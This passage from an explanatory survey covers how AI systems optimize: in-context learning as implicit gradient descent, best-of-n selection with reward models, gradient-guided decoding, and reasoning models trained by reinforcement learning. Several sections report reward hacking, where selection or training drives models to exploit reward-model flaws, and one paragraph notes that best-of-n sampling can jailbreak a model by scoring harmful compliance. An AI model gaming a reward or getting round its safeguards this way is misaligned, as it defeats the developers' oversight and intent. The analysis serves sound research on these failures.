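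Shen and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning directly on four text-classification datasets. They either put up to eight examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt, or fine-tuned the model on the same examples by gradient descent and left them out of the prompt. They then compared the ten most probable next tokens. These overlapped more between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between prompting and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also needed far more examples than prompting to reach comparable accuracy. On a task of sorting news stories by topic, its accuracy was 42 per cent with eight examples and 69 per cent with 512.

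The sparsity argument is fairly weak, because von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match the construction, and dense matrices can have a sparse product. The order argument applies less to a model that reads from left to right. *Beyond the Black Box* describes analyses in which such a model performs an online version of gradient descent, taking examples one at a time, so their order matters. But Shen and colleagues also tried versions of gradient descent that depend on order, and prompting was still much more sensitive to it.

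The fine-tuning comparison is good evidence against the idea that a prompt acts like fine-tuning the whole model, but weaker evidence against the narrower theory that the network fits a small internal model and changes nothing else. Shen and colleagues tried to test the narrower theory by fine-tuning one matrix in a middle or late layer, but they could not search everywhere an internal model might be. They concluded that the equivalence is an open hypothesis.

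There is already evidence that language models use a different mechanism, the induction head, which finds earlier places in the text that resemble the current one and copies what came next. Given 1, 2, 4, it would match the current 4 most strongly with the earlier 2 and predict another 4. It could not predict 8, because its output is a weighted average of items it has already read. A language model may well use both induction heads, which suit names and phrases that recur in a text, and gradient descent, which suits rules that extend beyond the examples. According to *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026), in-context learning behaves similarly to both gradient descent and classifiers that copy the label of the nearest example.

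### The Bayesian account

Another theory treats the prompt as evidence about which task the network has been given. Suppose a network was trained on sequences that follow one of two rules, "double the number" or "add one". After 1, 2, both rules are possible. After 1, 2, 4, only doubling is possible, so the network should predict 8. It reaches this answer by elimination, without fitting a model to the numbers. In the full theory, the network starts with a probability for each task in its training data and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it processes the prompt.

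The Bayesian account can be compatible with gradient descent, because Bayes' rule specifies which answer to give but not how to compute it. Von Oswald and colleagues note that in their tasks the best linear fit, with a suitable penalty on large parameters, is also the most probable Φ by Bayes' rule. Gradient descent could therefore be how a network carries out a Bayesian calculation. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a network's error into its distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor and the uncertainty that would remain even for that predictor. Only a longer prompt can reduce that uncertainty.

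Recent work on small networks suggests that the mechanism depends on the training data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before. Every sequence came from one of a fixed number of sources, each with its own probabilities. With few sources, the networks stored the sources in their weights and used the prompt to identify the current one. With many, they learned to count which symbols had followed the current symbol in the prompt, which also worked for sources not seen in training. In an intermediate range, they first learned to count and then, with further training, switched to identifying the source. As in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, more varied training favours computing the answer at run time.

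The Bayesian theory is hard to test on natural language. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the correct probabilities, so researchers cannot distinguish a real Bayesian calculation from a good heuristic. The best-known result supporting the theory, from 2022, holds for an ideal predictor trained on a particular mixture of artificial sources. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that this result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts.

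In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds where they could calculate the right probabilities, such as one with fictional protein classes and laboratory tests. They asked language models to state their probabilities as the test results came in. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. They did dramatically better when they could reason in text and run code, and reasoning models computed the exact probabilities in the simpler worlds. Stated probabilities don't directly show what happens inside a forward pass, but these results are some evidence that a single pass is poorly suited to careful updating.

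### Context as a change to the weights

It is also possible to describe the effect of a prompt without knowing the mechanism. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that a prompt affects a transformer's output exactly as a certain small change to its weights would. An attention layer passes its output to a further layer, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix *W*. Let *a* be the attention output for the current token without the context, and *a*′ the output with it. Then the change

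Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

satisfies (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa*′. With single numbers, if *W* is 3, *a* is 2 and *a*′ is 5, the context raises the product from 6 to 15. A change of 4.5 in *W* does the same without the context, since 7.5 × 2 is also 15. For matrices, Δ*W* has rank one, which means that it alters what the layer does with inputs along one direction and leaves inputs at right angles to it unaffected.

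Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to designs that developers now use, such as Llama, Mistral and Google's Gemma. They asked a small Gemma model for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then deleted the prompt and used their formula to change the weights, and the model produced the same forecast token for token. With less precise arithmetic, a basic version of the formula matched 87.5 per cent of the tokens, and a more stable version matched all of them.

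This does not show that the model learns by gradient descent, or that it optimizes anything. The computer never calculates Δ*W* during normal use. Dherin and colleagues write the successive weight changes from a growing prompt as steps of gradient descent, but they explain that any series of changes can be written this way if the loss is chosen to fit. The equivalence holds even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Their evidence for learning is a separate experiment on linear regression, in which the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning.

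Another limit is that the exact change depends on the current token, so Goldwaser and colleagues had to recalculate it for each word of the forecast. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a way to combine many such changes into one reusable but approximate "thought patch".

Even so, the equivalence is another reason not to assume that a network with fixed weights will behave in a fixed way, because for any single token, a new prompt can have the same effect as an edit to the weights.

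### Prediction error as the objective

The small transformers are the clearest known case of a network that optimizes within its own forward pass. In the best-understood ones, the network adjusts the parameters of an internal linear model to reduce squared error on its own input. It keeps the result only in its activations, which disappear when the sequence ends. Training produced this procedure, although researchers chose tasks that reward it. Von Oswald and colleagues call it a concrete toy model of mesa-optimization. A strict reader of Hubinger and colleagues' definition might object that a gradient step follows the slope of the error without comparing alternatives.

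These networks also have a very limited objective. The in-context loss covers only items that the network has already read, which its predictions cannot change. A network that reads 1, 2, 4 adjusts its model until doubling fits, but it has no preference for 8 coming next and no way to make that happen. Fitting past data better is not the kind of objective that worried Hubinger and colleagues. An agent could use the fitted model to choose its actions, but its goal would have to come from elsewhere.

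A prompt that contains scores may supply an objective. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) considers prompts that list a model's earlier answers with a grade for each. It proves that attention layers with certain weights would shift the next answer towards the highly graded ones, in the same direction as a policy gradient, a standard method for training a system to earn more reward. The match is exact only in a simplified model, and whoever writes the grades still decides what counts as a good answer.

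## Choosing the best of many samples with a reward model

A program outside the network can also supply an objective, by scoring the network's answers and choosing among them. In the simplest case, called best-of-*n* sampling, the program draws *n* answers to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Developers typically train it on pairs of answers to give the higher score to the one people preferred.

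Choosing the best of many samples is almost pure selection in Demski's terms. It is cruder than AlphaGo Zero's tree search, in which early simulations determine where later ones go. The language model never receives the reward model's scores, so it can't use them to improve later drafts.

### How far selection moves the answers

We can rank each answer a model might give by *u*, the fraction of draws that score no higher. A single draw is equally likely to have any *u* between 0 and 1. The best of *n* draws falls below a given *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. Its density is therefore *n u*ⁿ⁻¹, which at *u* = 1 is *n* times the density for a single draw.

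The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the natural logarithm of the factor by which selection has made it more probable, then average over the answers that the program returns. The logarithm of *n u*ⁿ⁻¹ is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*, and log *u* averages −1/*n* among the winners, so the result is

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

This gives 1.40 nats for *n* = 10 and 3.62 nats for *n* = 100. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. These values mean that selection makes the returned answers, on a geometric average, about 4 times as probable when *n* is 10 and about 37 times as probable when *n* is 100. Once *n* is large, each further bit requires twice as many draws.

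Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, although many papers have treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, which doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.62 at *n* = 100 and keeps growing with *n*. It is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that *n* draws rarely contain the same one twice, which is a reasonable assumption for essays but not for multiple-choice questions.

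Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of *n* samples outscores a fresh draw at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, or 91 per cent for *n* = 10. This is because the fresh draw has a one in *n* + 1 chance of being the best of all *n* + 1. Most of the gain in this win rate therefore comes from the first few samples.

Neither limit depends on what the score measures. An attacker can use the same procedure to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker only has to replace the reward model with a score for harmful compliance. A divergence of 3.62 nats measures how strongly a program has selected among samples, not whether the answers improved.

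### A rare flaw that selection makes common

Suppose that 1 answer in 100 exploits a flaw in the reward model and always gets the highest score. Best-of-*n* returns such an answer whenever at least one of the *n* samples is of this kind, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Suppose also that these answers have quality 0, that the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in quality, and that the reward model ranks the rest perfectly. The average quality of the returned answer is then 0.99ⁿ × *n*/(*n* + 1).

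| Answers drawn | Chance of returning an exploit | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 |

The best number of draws is 9 or 10. Beyond that, each extra draw adds less by improving the choice among ordinary answers than it loses by raising the risk of an exploit. The weights are the same in every row, and only the number of draws changes.

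The reward model's score is a proxy for what people want, and the fall in quality is called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its preference labels. As they selected more strongly for a high proxy score, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

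### When more samples start to hurt

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) examine when this pattern must occur. They consider any method with a single setting, such as *n*, that shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers as the setting increases. Inference-time reward hacking occurs when increasing the setting further still raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward. They call the point where this begins the hacking threshold.

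Their main theorem states that if the true reward is bounded, its average has at most one turning point as the setting increases. The shape of the curve depends on whether higher-scoring answers are better or worse at each end of the score range. If they are better near the bottom and worse near the top, the average true reward rises and then falls. If they are worse near the bottom and better near the top, it falls and then rises. If they are better at both ends, more selection always helps, and if they are worse at both ends, it hurts from the start.

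The theorem as stated is too general. Suppose answers in the bottom half by proxy score have a true reward of 0, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles have a reward of 1, those between the 90th and 99th are exploits with a reward of 0, and the top 1 per cent have a reward of 1. The true reward is bounded, and the theorem covers best-of-*n*. But the average true reward climbs to 0.63 at three draws, drops to 0.29 at 25 and reaches 0.99 at 500, so it has two turning points. The theorem's conclusion does hold if true reward has only one turning point as the proxy score rises. Many real reward models probably meet this condition, because their scores are informative up to some level and misleading above it.

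### Tuning how hard to select

If there is a single peak, a developer can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune, which needs a sample of answers with both a proxy score and a true reward. The true reward might come from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every request. The procedure replaces each proxy score by its percentile *u* and then looks for the *n* at which

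∫ *r*(*u*) (1 + *n* log *u*) *u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u* = 0,

where *r*(*u*) is the average true reward at that percentile and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is the rate at which the average true reward changes with *n*. The factor in brackets is positive above the percentile *e*^(−1/*n*) and negative below it. At *n* = 10 the dividing line is about the 90th percentile, so drawing slightly more answers takes probability from answers below that line and gives it to answers above. HedgeTune stops where the exchange no longer pays. If the reward has several turning points, though, the equation has several solutions, and some of them may be low points.

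A developer cannot adjust *n* finely, because it has to be a whole number. Soft best-of-*n* adds a second setting, λ. It draws *n* answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to *e* raised to λ times the score. When λ is zero the scores have no effect, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-*n*.

Khalaf and colleagues introduced Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of draws random. The program samples a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one to guarantee at least one answer, draws that many answers and keeps the best. The developer can set μ to any positive value, so the strength of selection varies smoothly.

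For a given divergence from the original model, the highest possible average score comes from multiplying each answer's probability by *e* raised to λ times its score, then rescaling. Nobody can do this exactly for a language model, because it requires scoring every possible answer. When scores are expressed as percentiles, Best-of-Poisson reaches the same average score as this ideal method with at most 0.007 nats of extra divergence. It is therefore nearly optimal at raising the proxy score, but just as vulnerable to errors in that score.

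### Experiments with flawed reward models

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the theory on a reward model they had deliberately damaged. A small open language model, Pythia, wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The researchers treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward and made a proxy whose scores ran opposite to it among the top answers. Under both best-of-*n* and Best-of-Poisson, the true reward rose and then fell as they drew more samples. Even when only the top 5 per cent of answers had misleading scores, soft best-of-*n* with a well-chosen λ beat ordinary best-of-*n* by about 10 per cent from roughly 50 draws onwards.

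Because the researchers put that flaw in by hand, the result mainly confirms the arithmetic. In a second experiment, the flaws arose from training. It used 1,000 prompts with 12,600 answers each, and a reward model called AlpacaRM supplied the true scores. The researchers trained much smaller proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, sometimes with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between human raters. They ran every combination with four random seeds and evaluated the proxies on 800 of the prompts.

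Hacking was worse with flipped labels and with less training data. Some proxies were so poor that true reward fell from the first extra draw, and returning a single answer was best. In other runs, true reward stayed flat or declined for a long time, then suddenly improved at large *n*. A developer who stopped at the first sign of decline would have missed that improvement. Where true reward peaked, soft best-of-*n* with the right λ reached about the same maximum and then stayed nearly level as *n* grew.

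These results are better evidence about real systems than those from the damaged proxy, although AlpacaRM is an imperfect model of human preferences. Khalaf and colleagues also found hacking on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of exam-style questions with known answers, so the true reward there did not depend on another model. Hacking occurred even with reward models of 8 billion weights, far larger than the proxies in the second experiment.

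HedgeTune corrects for a flaw only if the calibration sample contains it, so an exploit that appears once in a million answers would probably go uncorrected. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block instead use pessimism, which generally means marking down answers whose scores are unreliable.

### Gradient descent on a draft answer

Best-of-*n* uses only the reward model's final number. Because the reward model is a neural network, a program can also calculate the gradient, written ∇, which shows how small changes to the answer would raise or lower that number. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to run gradient descent while the language model is writing. Ordinary software carries out this gradient descent explicitly, whereas the small transformers of the previous section at most imitate it in their activations.

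The program changes neither network's weights. It adjusts the logits, the numbers that the language model outputs for every possible token and that softmax turns into probabilities. It works through an answer as follows:

1. The language model writes a complete draft, and the program saves the logits at every position.
2. The program calculates a loss for the draft, −λ*r*(*y*) − log *p*(*y*), where *r*(*y*) is the reward model's score for the draft *y* and *p*(*y*) is the probability that the language model gives it.
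3. It moves all the logits a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this 20 times.
4. It draws one token, the first, from the adjusted logits. If this matches the draft's first token, it keeps the token and moves on to the next position.
5. If the token is different, the language model writes a new continuation from it. The reward model scores both complete answers, and the program keeps the new token only if its answer scores higher.

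The second part of the loss penalises text to which the language model assigns low probability. Wang and colleagues included it because maximising the reward alone might turn the draft into strange text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Gradient descent also needs quantities that vary smoothly, but tokens are discrete. The program therefore uses the top-ranked token at each position to calculate the loss, but treats the choice as a smooth mixture of tokens to calculate the gradient.

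In a simplified example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise the value of the house by 150 per cent. Without the adjustment, the model multiplies 80,000 by 1.5, values the house at $120,000 and calculates a $10,000 loss. Gradient descent changes the multiplication sign to a plus, so the line begins "80,000 +". When the model later miscalculates the total, gradient descent changes the 120 to 200. This values the house at $200,000 and gives a profit of $70,000.

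A model that writes from left to right normally cannot change the multiplication sign once it has written it. Here the gradient carries information back from the end of the draft, so a poor final answer can change an early step.

### What the gradient adds

Wang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-8 sampling on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. In the "single answer" column, the model takes the most probable token at each step.

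| Model | Single answer | Best of 8 | ∇-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 43.8 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.2 | 77.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.6 | 52.2 | 55.8 |

Plain selection gives most of the improvement over a single answer. The gradient method solved between 4 and 18 more problems out of 500 than best-of-8 in a single run, so the smallest lead could easily be luck. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a harder American competition, taking the most common of eight answers beat the gradient method with both Qwen models.

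There is stronger evidence that the gradient steers the text towards higher scores. If a program draws eight answers in turn and compares each with the best so far, about 66 per cent fail to improve the score. With the gradient method, between 29 and 40 per cent failed, depending on the model.

The method needed up to 40 per cent fewer model calls than best-of-8, partly because it often rewrote only the later part of an answer. But one of these calls can process a whole draft and its gradient. In a simulated deployment on 83 problems, the method did about 26 times as much arithmetic as best-of-8 and took 152 seconds against 136. The times are close because graphics chips process a whole draft in parallel much more efficiently than they generate tokens one by one.

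Wang and colleagues describe their method as a "deamortized" version of a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm because it optimizes each answer directly instead of training the weights in advance. They prove that both methods lead to the same distribution, the ideal reweighting that Best-of-Poisson approximates. The proof assumes that text can vary continuously and that the descent includes random noise and runs indefinitely. The working program takes 20 steps without noise, so the proof helps explain the idea but doesn't exactly apply to the program.

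Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, propose another method of this family. They argue that best-of-*n* is limited by the quality of what the model would write anyway and is vulnerable to reward hacking. Gradients clearly help with the first problem, since they can lead to answers that would not appear in eight or even a thousand draws. For the same reason, they could make reward hacking worse. A flaw in the reward model that only one answer in a billion exploits is nearly harmless under best-of-100, but a gradient could lead straight to it. The penalty on improbable text guards against this, and its strength depends on λ.

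### After the program returns the answer

Engineers wrote both of these loops and chose the score and the stopping rule, so good results from them are no evidence that a language model would search for high-scoring answers if nobody had written the loop. Once they return an answer, both programs end and discard the losing drafts or adjusted logits, and the next request starts from the same distribution as before. Other programs keep the winners and use them to produce the next generation of candidates.

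A developer can make the effect permanent by training the network on the winning answers. Meta's training of its open model Llama 2 included such a step, as Beirami and colleagues note. AlphaGo Zero's network was similarly trained to predict the moves that its tree search selected. After retraining, the network gives on its first draw the sort of answer that previously took many draws to find, including any exploits that the reward model failed to catch.

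## Reasoning models that think in text before answering

In best-of-*n*, the model generates each candidate separately, so no candidate can build on an earlier one. A language model can also try several approaches within a single answer, where each attempt stays in the context and can affect the next. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length. Such a model writes out its working before it answers, in a chain of thought, or trace, that can run to thousands of tokens.

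### Text as working memory

A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and the prompt lists 1,000 swaps. To answer at once, a model has to work out the ball's final position within those layers. If it instead writes down the position after every swap, at each step it only has to look up the last position and apply the next swap. The written positions serve as memory, and the model runs another full pass for each new token. With 60 layers and 1,000 written tokens, the computation can be up to 60,000 layers deep. The bottleneck is that only the chosen token gets from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next.

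Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much intermediate tokens help depends on how many a transformer may write for an input of length *n*.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of shallow circuits, whose depth stays fixed as the input grows |
| About log *n* | Little more, and still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
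| Proportional to *n* | Any problem that needs one pass through the input and a fixed number of states, such as the cup game |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A transformer can simulate any computer program if there is no limit on the length of the chain, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results. These theorems concern inputs of growing length, so a deep network may still handle a short list of swaps in one pass. The claims about what transformers cannot do rest on widely accepted but unproved conjectures. The results on what they can do assume a slightly idealised architecture and, like the gradient-descent constructions, show that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them.

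Models can also take extra steps without writing text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that repeatedly applies the same block of layers to its internal state before it outputs a token. Its provisional answers, read after each round, show that in 32 per cent of cases it settled on one answer and then switched to another, usually for the better.

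### Candidates and evaluator in one trace

In the 24 game, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) gave reasoning models the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8. The first attempt below comes from one of their traces, and the rest is invented.

| Text in the trace | Function |
|---|---|
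| 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 | First candidate |
| That makes 19, not 24. | Evaluator rejects it |
| Adding and subtracting these always gives an odd number. Since 8 × 3 is 24, look for a 3. | Change of approach |
| 13 − 12 + 2 | Second candidate |
| That makes 3, and 8 × 3 = 24. Each number appears once. | Evaluator accepts it |

The model tries different expressions, and its trace keeps every attempt, including the failed one. The same network proposes and checks the candidates, so an arithmetic mistake can lead it to reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. The target comes from the prompt, so a user could redirect the search by changing one number.

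A reasoning model comes closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer than anything found inside the chess networks, because it searches through possible answers for one that meets an explicit objective. But the search is spread over many forward passes and the text between them. The model would therefore probably qualify as a mesa-optimizer, but only if the text it writes for itself is counted along with the network's internal activations.

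The text a model writes before answering can contribute to its computation without accurately describing it. Lu and colleagues found final answers that contradicted the preceding reasoning or did not use it.

### How reinforcement learning produces these traces

The best-documented example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers started with a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They gave the first version, R1-Zero, no worked examples of reasoning. For each question, training went as follows:

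1. The model wrote 16 responses, each with its reasoning first and its answer after.
2. Software checked each final answer against the known one, or ran the code against tests. It also rewarded the right layout, but gave no marks for the reasoning itself.
3. The training algorithm calculated each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
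4. It adjusted the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward, leaving out the reward for layout, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The procedure resembles best-of-*n* followed by retraining on the best answers, but with a much better evaluator. DeepSeek avoided reward models at this stage because it had found that, in large-scale training, the model learns to exploit their flaws.

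During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. In one trace, the model stops partway through solving an equation and starts again from the original problem. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, on readable examples as well.

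Developers can also put the search into the training data themselves. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) ran a version of A\*, a classic search algorithm, on number puzzles like the 24 game. It flattened the search tree into a line of text, with the word BACK wherever the algorithm abandoned a branch, and trained a model to imitate that text. The paper does not assume that the trained model runs A\* internally.

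### Whether o1 used a search algorithm

OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024, along with a plot showing that its accuracy rose steadily with run-time computation. This looked like a sign of hidden tree search, since the amount of computation a search program uses is easy to adjust. The newsletter Interconnects initially suggested that o1 ran a shallow search with a verifier for each reasoning step.

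A few months later, *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, in the same newsletter, reversed that position and argued that the plot doesn't require a search. OpenAI could have sampled many answers, grouped them by how many tokens they happened to use, and plotted the share of right answers in each group. A reader of the newsletter added that OpenAI had called o1 a model, not a system, and that each trace the company published followed a single path.

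OpenAI's documents support the second view. Its system card for o1 (2024) describes training the model with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason in a chain of thought. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o1 tests and refines its work within a single sample. The hand-written selection program belonged to a separate system, o1-ioi, which OpenAI built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils.

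For each part of a problem, that program drew 10,000 solutions, grouped the ones that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 solutions per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600. Submitting 50 solutions at random would have scored 156.

OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems without the grouping and ranking, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared their outputs. Engineers had designed a similar check for o1-ioi, but o3 learned to do this in training. OpenAI still drew 1,024 answers per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation, so a program outside the model did some of the selecting.

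o1 therefore very likely had no tree search at run time, although most of the direct evidence comes from OpenAI's own statements. DeepSeek's results make that account more credible, because rewarding final answers was enough to produce similar behaviour. Loops that run outside the model are still useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad by sampling, grouping and ranking solutions from an open model. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a program that refines solutions over several rounds.

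### Systematic search or wandering

A reasoning model may often reconsider its steps in text and still search poorly. Lu and colleagues call an exploration systematic if it takes only legal steps, reaches a solution, and visits only states that help to find a solution or rule out an alternative. They argue that reasoning models wander instead, and that this is hard to see on small problems.

Their argument uses a tree of choices *d* levels deep with *m* solutions at the bottom. If a model has a probability *q* of not skipping the branch it needs at each level, its chance of finding a solution is

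1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*.

With *q* = 0.95 and ten solutions, the model almost always succeeds at a depth of 10. Its chance of success falls to 57 per cent at a depth of 50 and 6 per cent at 100. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula treats the solutions as independent when neighbouring solutions share branches.

In the study, six models, including o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worked on eight tasks with known procedures and wrote their steps in a fixed notation that software could check. When asked to list every distinct ordering of some items, all six found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew. In the 24 game, one model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 repeatedly before it reached the solution, and another repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. A conventional search program avoids such repetition by keeping a list of the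 states it has visited.

These models date from early 2025, so the frequency of such errors may have changed a lot since then. Small lapses also matter more when the task is to list every ordering than when it is to find one solution. A model that can run code can avoid the problem by writing a program that searches systematically, as o3 did to check its solutions.

Backtracking alone is an unreliable sign that a model is searching well. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) tested models on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The untrained model backtracked 114 times per puzzle on average and solved none. After training on correct solutions only, it almost never backtracked and solved 29 per cent. After training that included failed branches and recoveries, it backtracked between four and five times per puzzle and solved 50 per cent. In the spatial puzzles of *Mind the Gap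 Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), the weaker models backtracked heavily and the stronger ones hardly at all.

### New ability or more reliable sampling

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does anything more. They measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* per attempt, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is also the success rate of best-of-*k* with a perfect evaluator.

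They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but pass@256 fell. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's traces improved its results at every *k*.

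Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@256. Suppose the base model solves one problem on 30 per cent of attempts and another on 2 per cent, while the trained model solves the first on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the result of Yue and colleagues to this effect, in which training pushes success rates towards 100 per cent on some problems and zero on others.

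Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that base models often reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted a right answer only if another language model judged its reasoning correct, the trained model led at every *k* up to 1,024. Luck probably explains only part of Yue and colleagues' result. They had checked by hand 25 hard problems that a base model solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24. Their programming results followed the same pattern, and a program seldom passes a full set of tests by accident.

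A second reply is that gains and losses can cancel out in the average. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a base model with 7 billion weights had failed in all 256 attempts. Training enabled the model to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 in a row.

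Their better evidence comes from training only on problems that the model failed in all eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, but hardly changed it on three larger sets. So training can extend the range of problems a model solves, though it did so only slightly in this experiment.

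In a more controlled experiment on what the training changes, *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), three versions of a small model learned to solve puzzles in an unfamiliar arithmetic. One worked forwards from the start, one worked backwards from the result, and one used either method at random. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the forward-only version scored about 60 per cent, the backward-only version about 50, and the version with both methods at least 95, mainly because it had learned which method suited which puzzle. The researchers saw no new method emerge.

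Reinforcement learning may, however, teach models to combine methods they already know. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on number puzzles could solve puzzles with more numbers, using solution structures that were absent from training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a small model's accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 per cent. But *OMEGA* (2025) reports accuracy near zero on mathematics problems that required a new strategy. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved results at large *k* only if the model had not already been trained on solutions to the same questions.

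Reinforcement learning in these experiments mostly made existing methods more reliable and helped models choose and combine them. The models were small or medium-sized and the training was fairly short, so the results don't show the limits of longer training on larger models. The difference between a new method and a previously rare one matters little to someone who draws one answer, but more to someone who runs a search around the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated sampling is most useful on problems that a base model solves occasionally and a trained one may no longer solve.

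### Accuracy and run-time computation

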